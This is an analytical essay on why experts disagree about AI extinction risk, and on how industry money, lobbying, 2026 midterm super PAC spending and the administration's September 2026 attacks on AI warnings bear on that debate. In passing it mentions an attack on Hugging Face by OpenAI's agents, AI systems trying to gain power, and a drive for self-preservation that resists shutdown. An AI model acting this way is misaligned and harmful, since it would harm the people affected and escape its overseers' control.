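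Careful people can keep disagreeing in a way that looks like stubbornness. The report gives two examples of how much the answer to a good question could change a participant's estimate. A concerned person at 25% thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an answer that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an answer that would raise his estimate to 3.4%. Any other answer would lower it to 0.4%. If both get the less likely answer, their estimates end up within three points of each other. If the two questions are independent, the chance of this is 1 in 25. The chance that neither gets it is 16 in 25, and their estimates then end up further apart than they began.

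Neither side is being irrational. Someone who confidently expects next year's news to halve her estimate should halve it now. So people who still disagree after thinking hard will rarely know of a single question whose answer would lead them to agree.

The two groups also mostly differed on which questions mattered most. The concerned group wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would visibly try to gain power. Theory didn't impress the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 looks like a demonstration of roughly this kind, so it would be worth asking the same eleven people for their estimates again, and asking any who haven't changed their minds what was missing.

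Participants in both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. Seeing who still goes along when there is no new evidence would distinguish the two explanations, as it would for followers of a leader who changes position.

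### Why talk might change so little

The economist Robert Aumann proved that if fully rational people start from the same beliefs, their estimates must be equal once they all know each other's estimates and know that everyone is rational. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful. The disagreement in the collaboration therefore doesn't show that anyone was being unreasonable. If one person starts from the observation that most change is slow and another from the extinction of the mammoths, they can't find out in eight weeks which comparison is better.

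Opponents in adversarial collaborations also commonly finish without agreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the answers of scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they hadn't, and 41% said that it was complicated. If researchers often fail to agree on questions they can test in a laboratory, a stalemate over the year 2100 is weak evidence that AI experts are unusually tribal.

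Temperament may also contribute to the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the sceptics may be more conscientious, because they worked longer, met more of their deadlines and answered more emails. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and the difference in effort may just be because superforecasters are used to this kind of work.

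Rosenberg and colleagues also mention motivated reasoning, and their results don't rule it out. A participant could keep the same estimate through eight weeks of calls because they would lose friends by changing it, or because they honestly think the world changes slowly.

Part of the trouble is that people can give the same estimate of AI risk for different reasons. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for the risk, and how strong the evidence is against it. One person may say 0.1% because he has good evidence that AI is safe, and another because he has seen no good evidence of danger. The second should raise his estimate much more after an alarming test result. If he doesn't, loyalty becomes a more plausible explanation for his view.

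### What podcast guests say

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the roots of the disagreement in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which scientists, investors and company heads talk for two or three hours at a time. Unlike adversarial collaborations, which need opponents who are willing to spend weeks with each other, the study did not ask anyone to take part. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026.

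Two language models separately broke each guest's arguments about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third model compared their work and wrote the final version. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. The models also supplied unstated premises that an argument needed. They then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about extinction, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the others were settled.

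LeCun, for example, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so engineers can add guardrails as they go, and he thinks people could use good AIs against any that go rogue. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and says people could not recover from a mistake that killed everyone. Neither man thinks extinction would be acceptable, but the models found seven disagreements between them. Four of these would disappear if the two men agreed on whether progress will be gradual enough to manage.

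Across all the disagreeing pairs on extinction, the averages were:

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Guests spend a lot of time on current facts but disagree about them relatively little. Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about what causes what and what will happen. The debate about jobs looks similar, though forecasts play an even larger part. In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions seem to matter more, but the sample was too small for Koçak and colleagues to be sure.

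This agrees with the adversarial collaboration's findings, and people can investigate causes and forecasts, at least in principle. But the method couldn't have detected self-interest. Guests don't cite their shares in a company as a premise, and the models wouldn't have added this, because they supply only the premises an argument needs to make sense, and a financial motive isn't one of them. Koçak and colleagues say clearly that they study the reasoning people express, which may differ from their private reasoning. They find the match with the earlier study somewhat reassuring, but its participants were also giving reasons to an audience.

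The models' sorting of disagreements into types is also sometimes questionable. Mark Zuckerberg imagines AIs joining meetings as realistic team members, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes AI designed to win human intimacy as a psychological and social weapon of mass destruction. The models classified this as a disagreement about facts, though most people would hear a value judgement in it. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking the extraction, not the sorting.

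Koçak and colleagues also have no category for disagreements about what counts as evidence. Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk can't be tested, and they classed one of his disagreements with Yudkowsky about this as a disagreement about values. The 11% for values therefore probably includes some disputes about method. The concerned and sceptical groups of 2023 were divided over much the same question.

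### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a survey to test whether many experts are unworried because they don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 answers.

Field found two clusters of views. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Other experts see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters are looser than these descriptions suggest, because Field drew them from correlations between answers, which can be quite modest. For example, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic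 risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

He also asked how well respondents knew some ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different aims will share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

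Field concludes from this that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites him as having shown that the disagreement follows partly from exposure to the key considerations, but he hasn't shown that. The correlation between knowing the concept of instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated is −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who is worried about AI has more reason to read about it.

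A handful of safety researchers could produce most of this correlation on their own. They were about 9% of the sample, probably seven people, since all nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of them had been through the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 (11 divided by 7), compared with about 3.3 for academics and people in industry. Suppose they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, with a standard deviation of 1.3 for the whole sample. The correlation would then be about −0.19 even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else's views.

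The survey's one experiment was more direct. Field randomly gave people one of four short texts, three warnings about powerful technology and an ordinary WIRED article, and asked for their opinions before and after. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a good summary of the arguments ought to have done more. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people finished that part. Field also suggests that people may be defensive about such views, which does not fit easily with his conclusion that they mostly need to learn the concepts.

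### Who becomes an expert

Safety researchers worry about AI more than other researchers do. Their opponents say they worry because they are paid to, but people choose their jobs partly because of what they already think.

Suppose 1,000 students finish degrees in machine learning, and 100 of them are seriously worried about extinction. Thirty of the worried students take jobs in AI safety, and so do nine of the other 900. Now 77% of the safety researchers are worried (30 of 39), compared with 7% of the people elsewhere (70 of 961). Someone who saw only these percentages could easily conclude that safety researchers worry because they are paid to, although nobody has changed their mind.

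The same reasoning applies to the charge that companies are optimistic out of self-interest. In the podcast study, industry guests were less pessimistic than academics about AI's risks and effects in general. Allowing for topic, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were about 43% lower for industry leaders and 55% lower for technical people in industry. The leaders, who usually have the most to gain, were also more likely than academics to be openly optimistic. This pattern would be expected if money affects what people say. It could also arise because people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to start companies that build it, and because Fridman chooses which of them to invite.

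Financial self-interest doesn't explain the answers of Field's industry respondents very well. They were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they disagreed more strongly than either academics or safety researchers that safety work slows progress and wastes time. By the same arithmetic, there were probably only 14 of them, so neither difference is strong evidence.

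Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earn the title by predicting events that happen soon enough to be checked, and predicting little change over a year or two is usually right. People who already expect little change may therefore do well and keep forecasting. Their record is a good reason to take their forecasts for 2030 seriously, but a weaker reason to do so for 2100.

Researchers would need to compare experts' forecasts by employer, shareholding and community to find out whether interests influence their views. The studies by Field and by Koçak and colleagues compare people by profession, which is a poor substitute because a professor may own a large stake in a start-up and an engineer at an AI company may own no shares.

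Asking the same people more than once would help most. A standing panel of experts, like the one the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *Introducing LEAP*, could record people's estimates before and after they change jobs. If selection is the whole explanation, those who join an AI company will have been less worried than their colleagues beforehand, and their level of worry will stay about the same. If their worry fades after they arrive, the job has probably changed their minds, though perhaps only because they have seen the safety work from the inside. Contractors who do the same work without owning shares would make a good comparison, because they see the same things but don't get richer when the share price rises.

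## Who gains from which message: statements, money and lobbying

Nobody has yet followed experts from job to job to see whether owning shares changes their minds. In the meantime, a listener has to decide how much to trust a speaker who gains by being believed. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is high, and then hears one warning. The table uses invented figures for how often three kinds of speaker would warn:

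| Speaker | Warns if the danger is high | Warns if it is low | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Someone who profits from warning | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Someone who loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |

The likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 for the neutral expert, 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 for the speaker who profits, and 0.4 ÷ 0.02 = 20 for the speaker who loses. Multiplying her starting odds of 1 to 9 by these ratios gives the estimates in the table.

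The speaker who profits from warning is the most likely of the three to warn the listener of a real danger. She discounts his warning because he would probably have given it even if the danger weren't real, but it still raises her estimate of the danger a little. His interest would be a reason to believe the opposite of what he says only if he warned more often when the danger was low than when it was high.

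The last column applies the same test to people who stay calm. An investor who would lose money by warning usually says nothing, however great the danger, so his silence should reassure a listener least. A listener who ignores a company head's warnings because the company sells AI should be just as careful with an investor's optimism.

It is hard to decide which row a speaker belongs in. When the head of an AI company warns about AI, he may frighten customers and invite regulation, or he may impress investors and handicap his rivals. With these figures, the choice of row changes the result by 55 percentage points.

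In September 2026, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that the danger was a hoax, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. This reasoning is backwards, because a warning counts most when it goes against the speaker's own interest (the third row), as it does when an executive asks for ruinous rules. Trump's question helps his case only if the executives had something else to gain. The New Republic also reported that Trump himself had spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects.

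All of this applies to testimony, where the listener relies on the speaker's judgement, but it doesn't apply in the same way to an argument. A roofer has an interest in saying that a roof leaks, but once he shows the owner the wet patch, the owner no longer has to take his word for it. The owner might still ask which parts of the attic he didn't show, because an interest can affect which evidence people look for and publish.

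### Baptists, bootleggers and salesmen

Among investors, "talking one's book" means publicly arguing for the view that raises the value of what one owns. Every camp in the AI debate accuses the others of doing this.

One version of the charge is that warnings are marketing, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Richard Seymour made a charge of this general kind in the socialist magazine Jacobin in September 2026. Marketing can't explain where the warnings came from, because Yudkowsky was writing about the danger long before companies sold chatbots, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about it freely. It may explain why companies repeat the warnings, though a chief executive can believe what he says and also notice that it helps him raise money.

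Another version is regulatory capture, in which firms get rules that serve them instead of restraining them. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed the legal shops. For Andreessen, the Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, and the bootleggers are company heads who want regulators to protect them from start-ups and free software. He also counts as bootleggers people whom donors pay to worry about AI.

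The "Bootleggers and Baptists" idea describes well how odd coalitions form, but it doesn't show whether the Baptists were right about drink. It also fits Andreessen's own side, where some people sincerely think that fifty different state AI laws would be a mess, and some investors would make money if Congress overrode those laws.

In October 2025, David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pigman, 2026, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, a report on Anthropic's political spending). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days that the California law the company had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it could hardly have been meant to harm start-ups.

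The people who reassure the public have investments too. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups. The firm also holds a large stake in OpenAI. This puts Andreessen in the third row, as someone who would lose by warning the public. His investments don't weaken his economic argument for growth, but they make his confidence that AI won't kill anyone weak evidence.

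Safety organisations depend on a few rich donors, two of whom, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This creates a conflict of interest when a safety organisation compares Anthropic with its competitors. It doesn't explain the warnings about superintelligence well, because several of the groups want to stop companies like Anthropic from building it at all, which would sharply reduce the value of Anthropic's shares. The donors are more likely to affect which researchers are paid to speak, since one who has looked hard for the danger and found little may have to say so unpaid.

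### What the companies did about three bills

The charges lead to different predictions about what a company will do when a legislature proposes a rule. If its warnings are only marketing, it should keep warning but oppose anything binding. If it wants regulatory capture, it should support rules that hurt smaller rivals more than they hurt it. If it is sincere, it should support at least some rules that cost it money.

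The forms that companies file about federal lobbying aren't much use here. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, but the forms name the bills a company lobbied on without saying which side it took. The companies' letters and public statements about state bills are more informative:

| Bill | Main duties | OpenAI | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
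| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | Safety plans, and liability for catastrophic harm, for models that cost over $100 million to train | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Endorsed it | Argued that many state AI bills may be unconstitutional |
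| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Welcomed the amended law, but wanted a federal one | A co-founder called the first version too broad; the company welcomed the amended law | Its founders funded a campaign against one of the bill's authors |

OpenAI's behaviour looks most like what the marketing charge predicts. In May 2023, Altman signed a warning about extinction and told the Senate he wanted a licensing agency. In August 2024, his company opposed California's SB 1047, the first strong bill that had a chance of becoming law. One possible innocent explanation is that OpenAI wanted a single national regulator and sincerely objected to a state one. The capture charge fits poorly, because a company that wanted to burden its rivals would have had a reason to back the bill.

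Anthropic's behaviour is more mixed. It backed SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on companies of its own size, which counts against Sacks's version of regulatory capture. But Anthropic already published the kind of safety plans that SB 53 requires, so the law added little to its obligations while making its competitors publish them too. On SB 1047, which might have burdened it much more, Anthropic first asked for weaker enforcement and then sent the governor a lukewarm letter that did not endorse the bill. Anthropic seems to want regulation, but to prefer rules it already follows.

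Researchers who study capture mostly worry that industry influence will lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of what Andreessen and Sacks describe. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that influence would have this weakening effect. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments consider. The study collected expert opinions and did not measure capture directly.

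The Brennan Center (2025) found that much of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan echoed industry lobbyists' talking points. This similarity is weak evidence that lobbying influenced the plan, because voters may have elected officials who already agreed with the lobbyists.

### Who paid for the midterms

The best records of money come from the November 2026 congressional elections. Most of the money passed through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. They must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

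Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and related nonprofits. The centre, which campaigns against big money in politics, thinks these donors meant to drown out ordinary voters. It says less about the donors also paying to defeat each other.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides the states' AI laws. It calls this a "national regulatory framework", a phrase that reporters at the news site NOTUS described as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, according to the newsletter HR NEWS (2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists donations of $25 million each from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, and a joint $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,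 and his wife, Anna. These donations total $75 million, nearly all of the $76 million that the main committee had reported receiving by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

Reporters more often cite $125 million, the network's own figure for the second half of 2025. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributes the same sum to the same donors. Presumably, either the other $49 million went to other parts of the network, such as its nonprofit arm, or the donors had only promised it.

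These donors mostly prefer Republicans. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to campaigns of all kinds, mainly Republican ones, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. But the three candidates that Leading the Future had helped most by early summer were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. AI policy seems to have mattered more than party, at least in this network.

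Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules for AI companies. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the network's super PACs (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

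Under this condition, Anthropic's money couldn't go to the super PACs, so Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that at least $5.5 million the nonprofit had passed on to them must have come from other donors. The nonprofit campaigns for transparency but doesn't publish these donors' names. Filings that Koltai later examined bring the anonymous total to $24.3 million, with $15.4 million for the committee that supports Democrats, $7.9 million for the one that supports Republicans and $1 million for a bipartisan one.

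The condition may also make little practical difference. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's research and events, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Some of the named donors also work at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, so they have a financial stake in how governments treat the company.

A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, appeared in June 2026. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a $5 million super PAC of technology workers and unions. It campaigned against candidates, including Democrats, who took the AI industry's money (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Its donors also have interests of their own; teachers' unions, for example, may care more about who controls AI in schools than about human extinction.

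### Why the totals differ

Gage puts spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million up to 6 November, with $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the side of stricter rules. She takes the figures from a tracker that follows a chosen list of committees. It counts "independent expenditures", meaning money spent for or against named candidates, as Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains. Other totals appear in Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They differ mostly because they count different things over different periods:

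| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $11.7 million | Both sides, to about 10 April | Transformer |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | Both sides, to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | A different tracker, 68 seats, to early November | Stan |
| At least $117 million | $63 million by Public First's own account, plus at least $54 million for Leading the Future | NDTV Profit |

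The largest total probably includes more than spending on campaigns for and against candidates. By mid-October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.2 million, but $47 million of this went to other committees, most of it to its own affiliates. A total that includes both the transfers to affiliates and what the affiliates then spend counts the same money twice.

Even careful counts of the spending differ somewhat. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan. That total is almost $10 million more than Gage's figure for the industry's whole side. Part of the gap comes from one Senate race, where the tracker had recorded $3.2 million for a candidate and journalists counted $4.8 million. The committees' next reports,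 due on 3 December, should clarify more of it.

The claim that the safety side outspent the industry by $44.4 million to $27.9 million depends on counting groups with quite different worries as one side. If Sledge's figure for the primaries is comparable with the one in UA.News, Public First spent about $23 million on them, less than Leading the Future. The safety side comes out ahead because the tracker's "pro-safety" label also covers the Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together. Gage classes both as populists, who object mainly to the people who control AI rather than to the technology.

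### The Bores race

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had named him as its first target.

It spent a little over $8 million against Bores. The lowest figure for the money on his side is $13.2 million, an FEC-based count for Public First's network. Later news reports put it at $15 million, and Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report that counts all supporters of regulation, puts it at $19 million. By any of these figures, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. He lost, with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39.1% when 85% of the vote had been counted.

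Leading the Future could therefore claim that it had made an example of him. But Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters punish politicians who regulate AI. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous as the industry's enemy. The margin was about four points, and with so many other factors involved, nobody can tell how the $8 million affected the result.

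### Who won, and whether the money helped

After the primaries, both networks spent much less. By 26 October, according to HR NEWS, Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general-election races and Public First $1.1 million. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the campaigners he interviewed think the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future says that money has more effect in primaries, where voters barely know the candidates. This explanation has some merit, because the primary usually decides who wins a safe seat.

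Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, NDTV Profit reported while two of the races were still undecided. These results reflect how the networks chose candidates more than what their money achieved, because a network that backs only favourites will win most of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, taken together, won every uncompetitive race, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races that Gage lists for it, including the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Democrat called Darline Graham "Data Center Darline".

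Party seems to explain the election results more simply than AI policy does, although Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and all the Democrats on Gage's list for Public First won. Four of the five Republicans on the list lost, although they had the same funder and the same policy on AI. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First, which is hard to explain as a victory for AI safety.

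The Guardrails Alliance's perfect record has the same problem. All five of its targets in the general election lost, but four were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The fifth race is more informative because Jimmy Gomez of California was a Democrat, and he lost to a candidate the group supported. One race isn't enough to show that AI money has become a liability for candidates.

### Advertisements about something else

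Very little of this money went on telling voters about AGI. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about the economy and immigration instead of AI, a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. None of the advertisements Koltai describes mentioned AI. One in Utah praised a Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's money paid for both. Public First's committees also ran advertisements for and against Trump, depending on the audience.

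The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found similar material on both sides, including an advertisement about a congresswoman "standing up to big pharma". One early attack on Bores did discuss AI, warning that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported.

Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, did try to change what people thought about AI itself. According to Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), it paid left-leaning influencers on TikTok and Instagram to repeat the industry's arguments without saying who was paying. That statement comes from a hostile campaign group and relies on an investigation in WIRED. Viewers would have taken the influencers for neutral experts and given their views far too much weight.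 If the account is right, this is the clearest case in the campaign of money causing a distortion.

Candidates did talk about AI, though seldom about extinction. Ynet, citing a Politico investigation, counts 659 Democratic advertisements in this election that mentioned data centres, after none between 2020 and 2024. It credits the safety side's success to turning an abstract fear of extinction into worries about jobs, children and noisy data centres. These worries are legitimate, but a politician who wins on them learns that her voters dislike data centres without learning what they think about AI that nobody can control. Exit polls are a better guide to that than election results.

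### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Andreessen's donations don't show whether he wants fast AI development because he owns the shares or bought the shares because he wanted fast AI development. The same goes for an Anthropic researcher who gives to Public First.

The filings also don't show whether the money changes politicians' positions. A congresswoman who votes against AI rules after receiving the industry's help may have changed her mind to please her supporters, or they may have picked her because they knew how she would vote. Many of the candidates whom Leading the Future backed had hardly any record on AI, so as a rough test, researchers could compare their votes in the next Congress with those of similar members whom no AI group supported. A better comparison would use candidates who won their primaries by a few hundred votes before either network took an interest in them, and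 follow what they said before and after the money arrived.

Even that would miss the politicians who kept quiet. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who thinks Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". If it succeeded with a state senator who was considering writing his own version of the RAISE Act, no committee would have needed to spend money on him, and his name wouldn't appear in any filing.

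## The campaign against AI warnings in September 2026

The super PACs mostly advertised about other subjects, but in September 2026 the Trump administration and its allies talked constantly about AI, and even more about the people who warn against it. Within about two weeks, the label "effective altruist", once little known outside technology and universities, appeared in a Pentagon post, in the New York Post and in a memo circulating in the White House.

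### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this was marketing. He also suggested that the laboratories might need a temporary ban on making models more capable.

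Coxon left two months before his equity was due to vest, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He lost financially by warning, so the charge that warnings are a sales technique does not fit him well.

Several people in the industry responded to Coxon's claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate more strictly or the laboratories slow down together.

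The Czech Computertrends report *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* adds that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that he considers the risk from current models low. It also notes that many researchers put the risk of extinction much lower, or at zero, because they don't expect AI's abilities to jump as suddenly as those giving the warnings assume.

paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he urged the government and the American laboratories to coordinate to limit the speed of AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it within hours. Coxon and Amodei seem to have agreed about the danger and disagreed about what to do, since Coxon left the industry and Amodei went on building. By the next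 day Coxon's thread had 169 million views.

### From "hoax" to "shrimp over families"

On Monday 14 September, Trump answered with six posts on Truth Social, Outlook India reported. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote, dismissing as a hoax the idea that AI would destroy the world and robots would march into American cities. He compared it with what he called the "Global Warming Scam" and with the Russia investigation. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he also put it in the same category as his impeachments. That day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

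Trump also wrote that the people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood are the same people who warned about climate change. Mother Jones quotes him calling them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" who work for people without America's interests at heart. A forecaster who has been wrong before deserves less trust, but that argument works only if the same people made both predictions. The researchers who alarmed the public in September train and test AI models for a living.

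Yet another group complains about data centres. Two days after Trump's posts, the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 to make data centres pay for the electricity grid improvements they need. Few Republicans in the House can be revolutionaries, yet nearly all of them must have thought that data centres could burden the people living near them.

By Tuesday the Pentagon had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and a White House account had shared it. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military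 into submission. By Thursday, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon's slogan presents effective altruism as unpatriotic without explaining what it is or contradicting anything Coxon said.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher rules. He had earlier claimed that this complex was behind a $1 billion plot to turn Americans against AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. A month before that report, according to Zeff (2025) in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately suggested that some safety advocates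 served themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive was among those giving the warnings that Sacks dismissed.

Later in September a memo aimed mainly at Amodei began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its writer is a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it "a White House memo", which makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Some effective altruists worry about whether shrimp suffer. He also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but doesn't directly tie them to Amodei.

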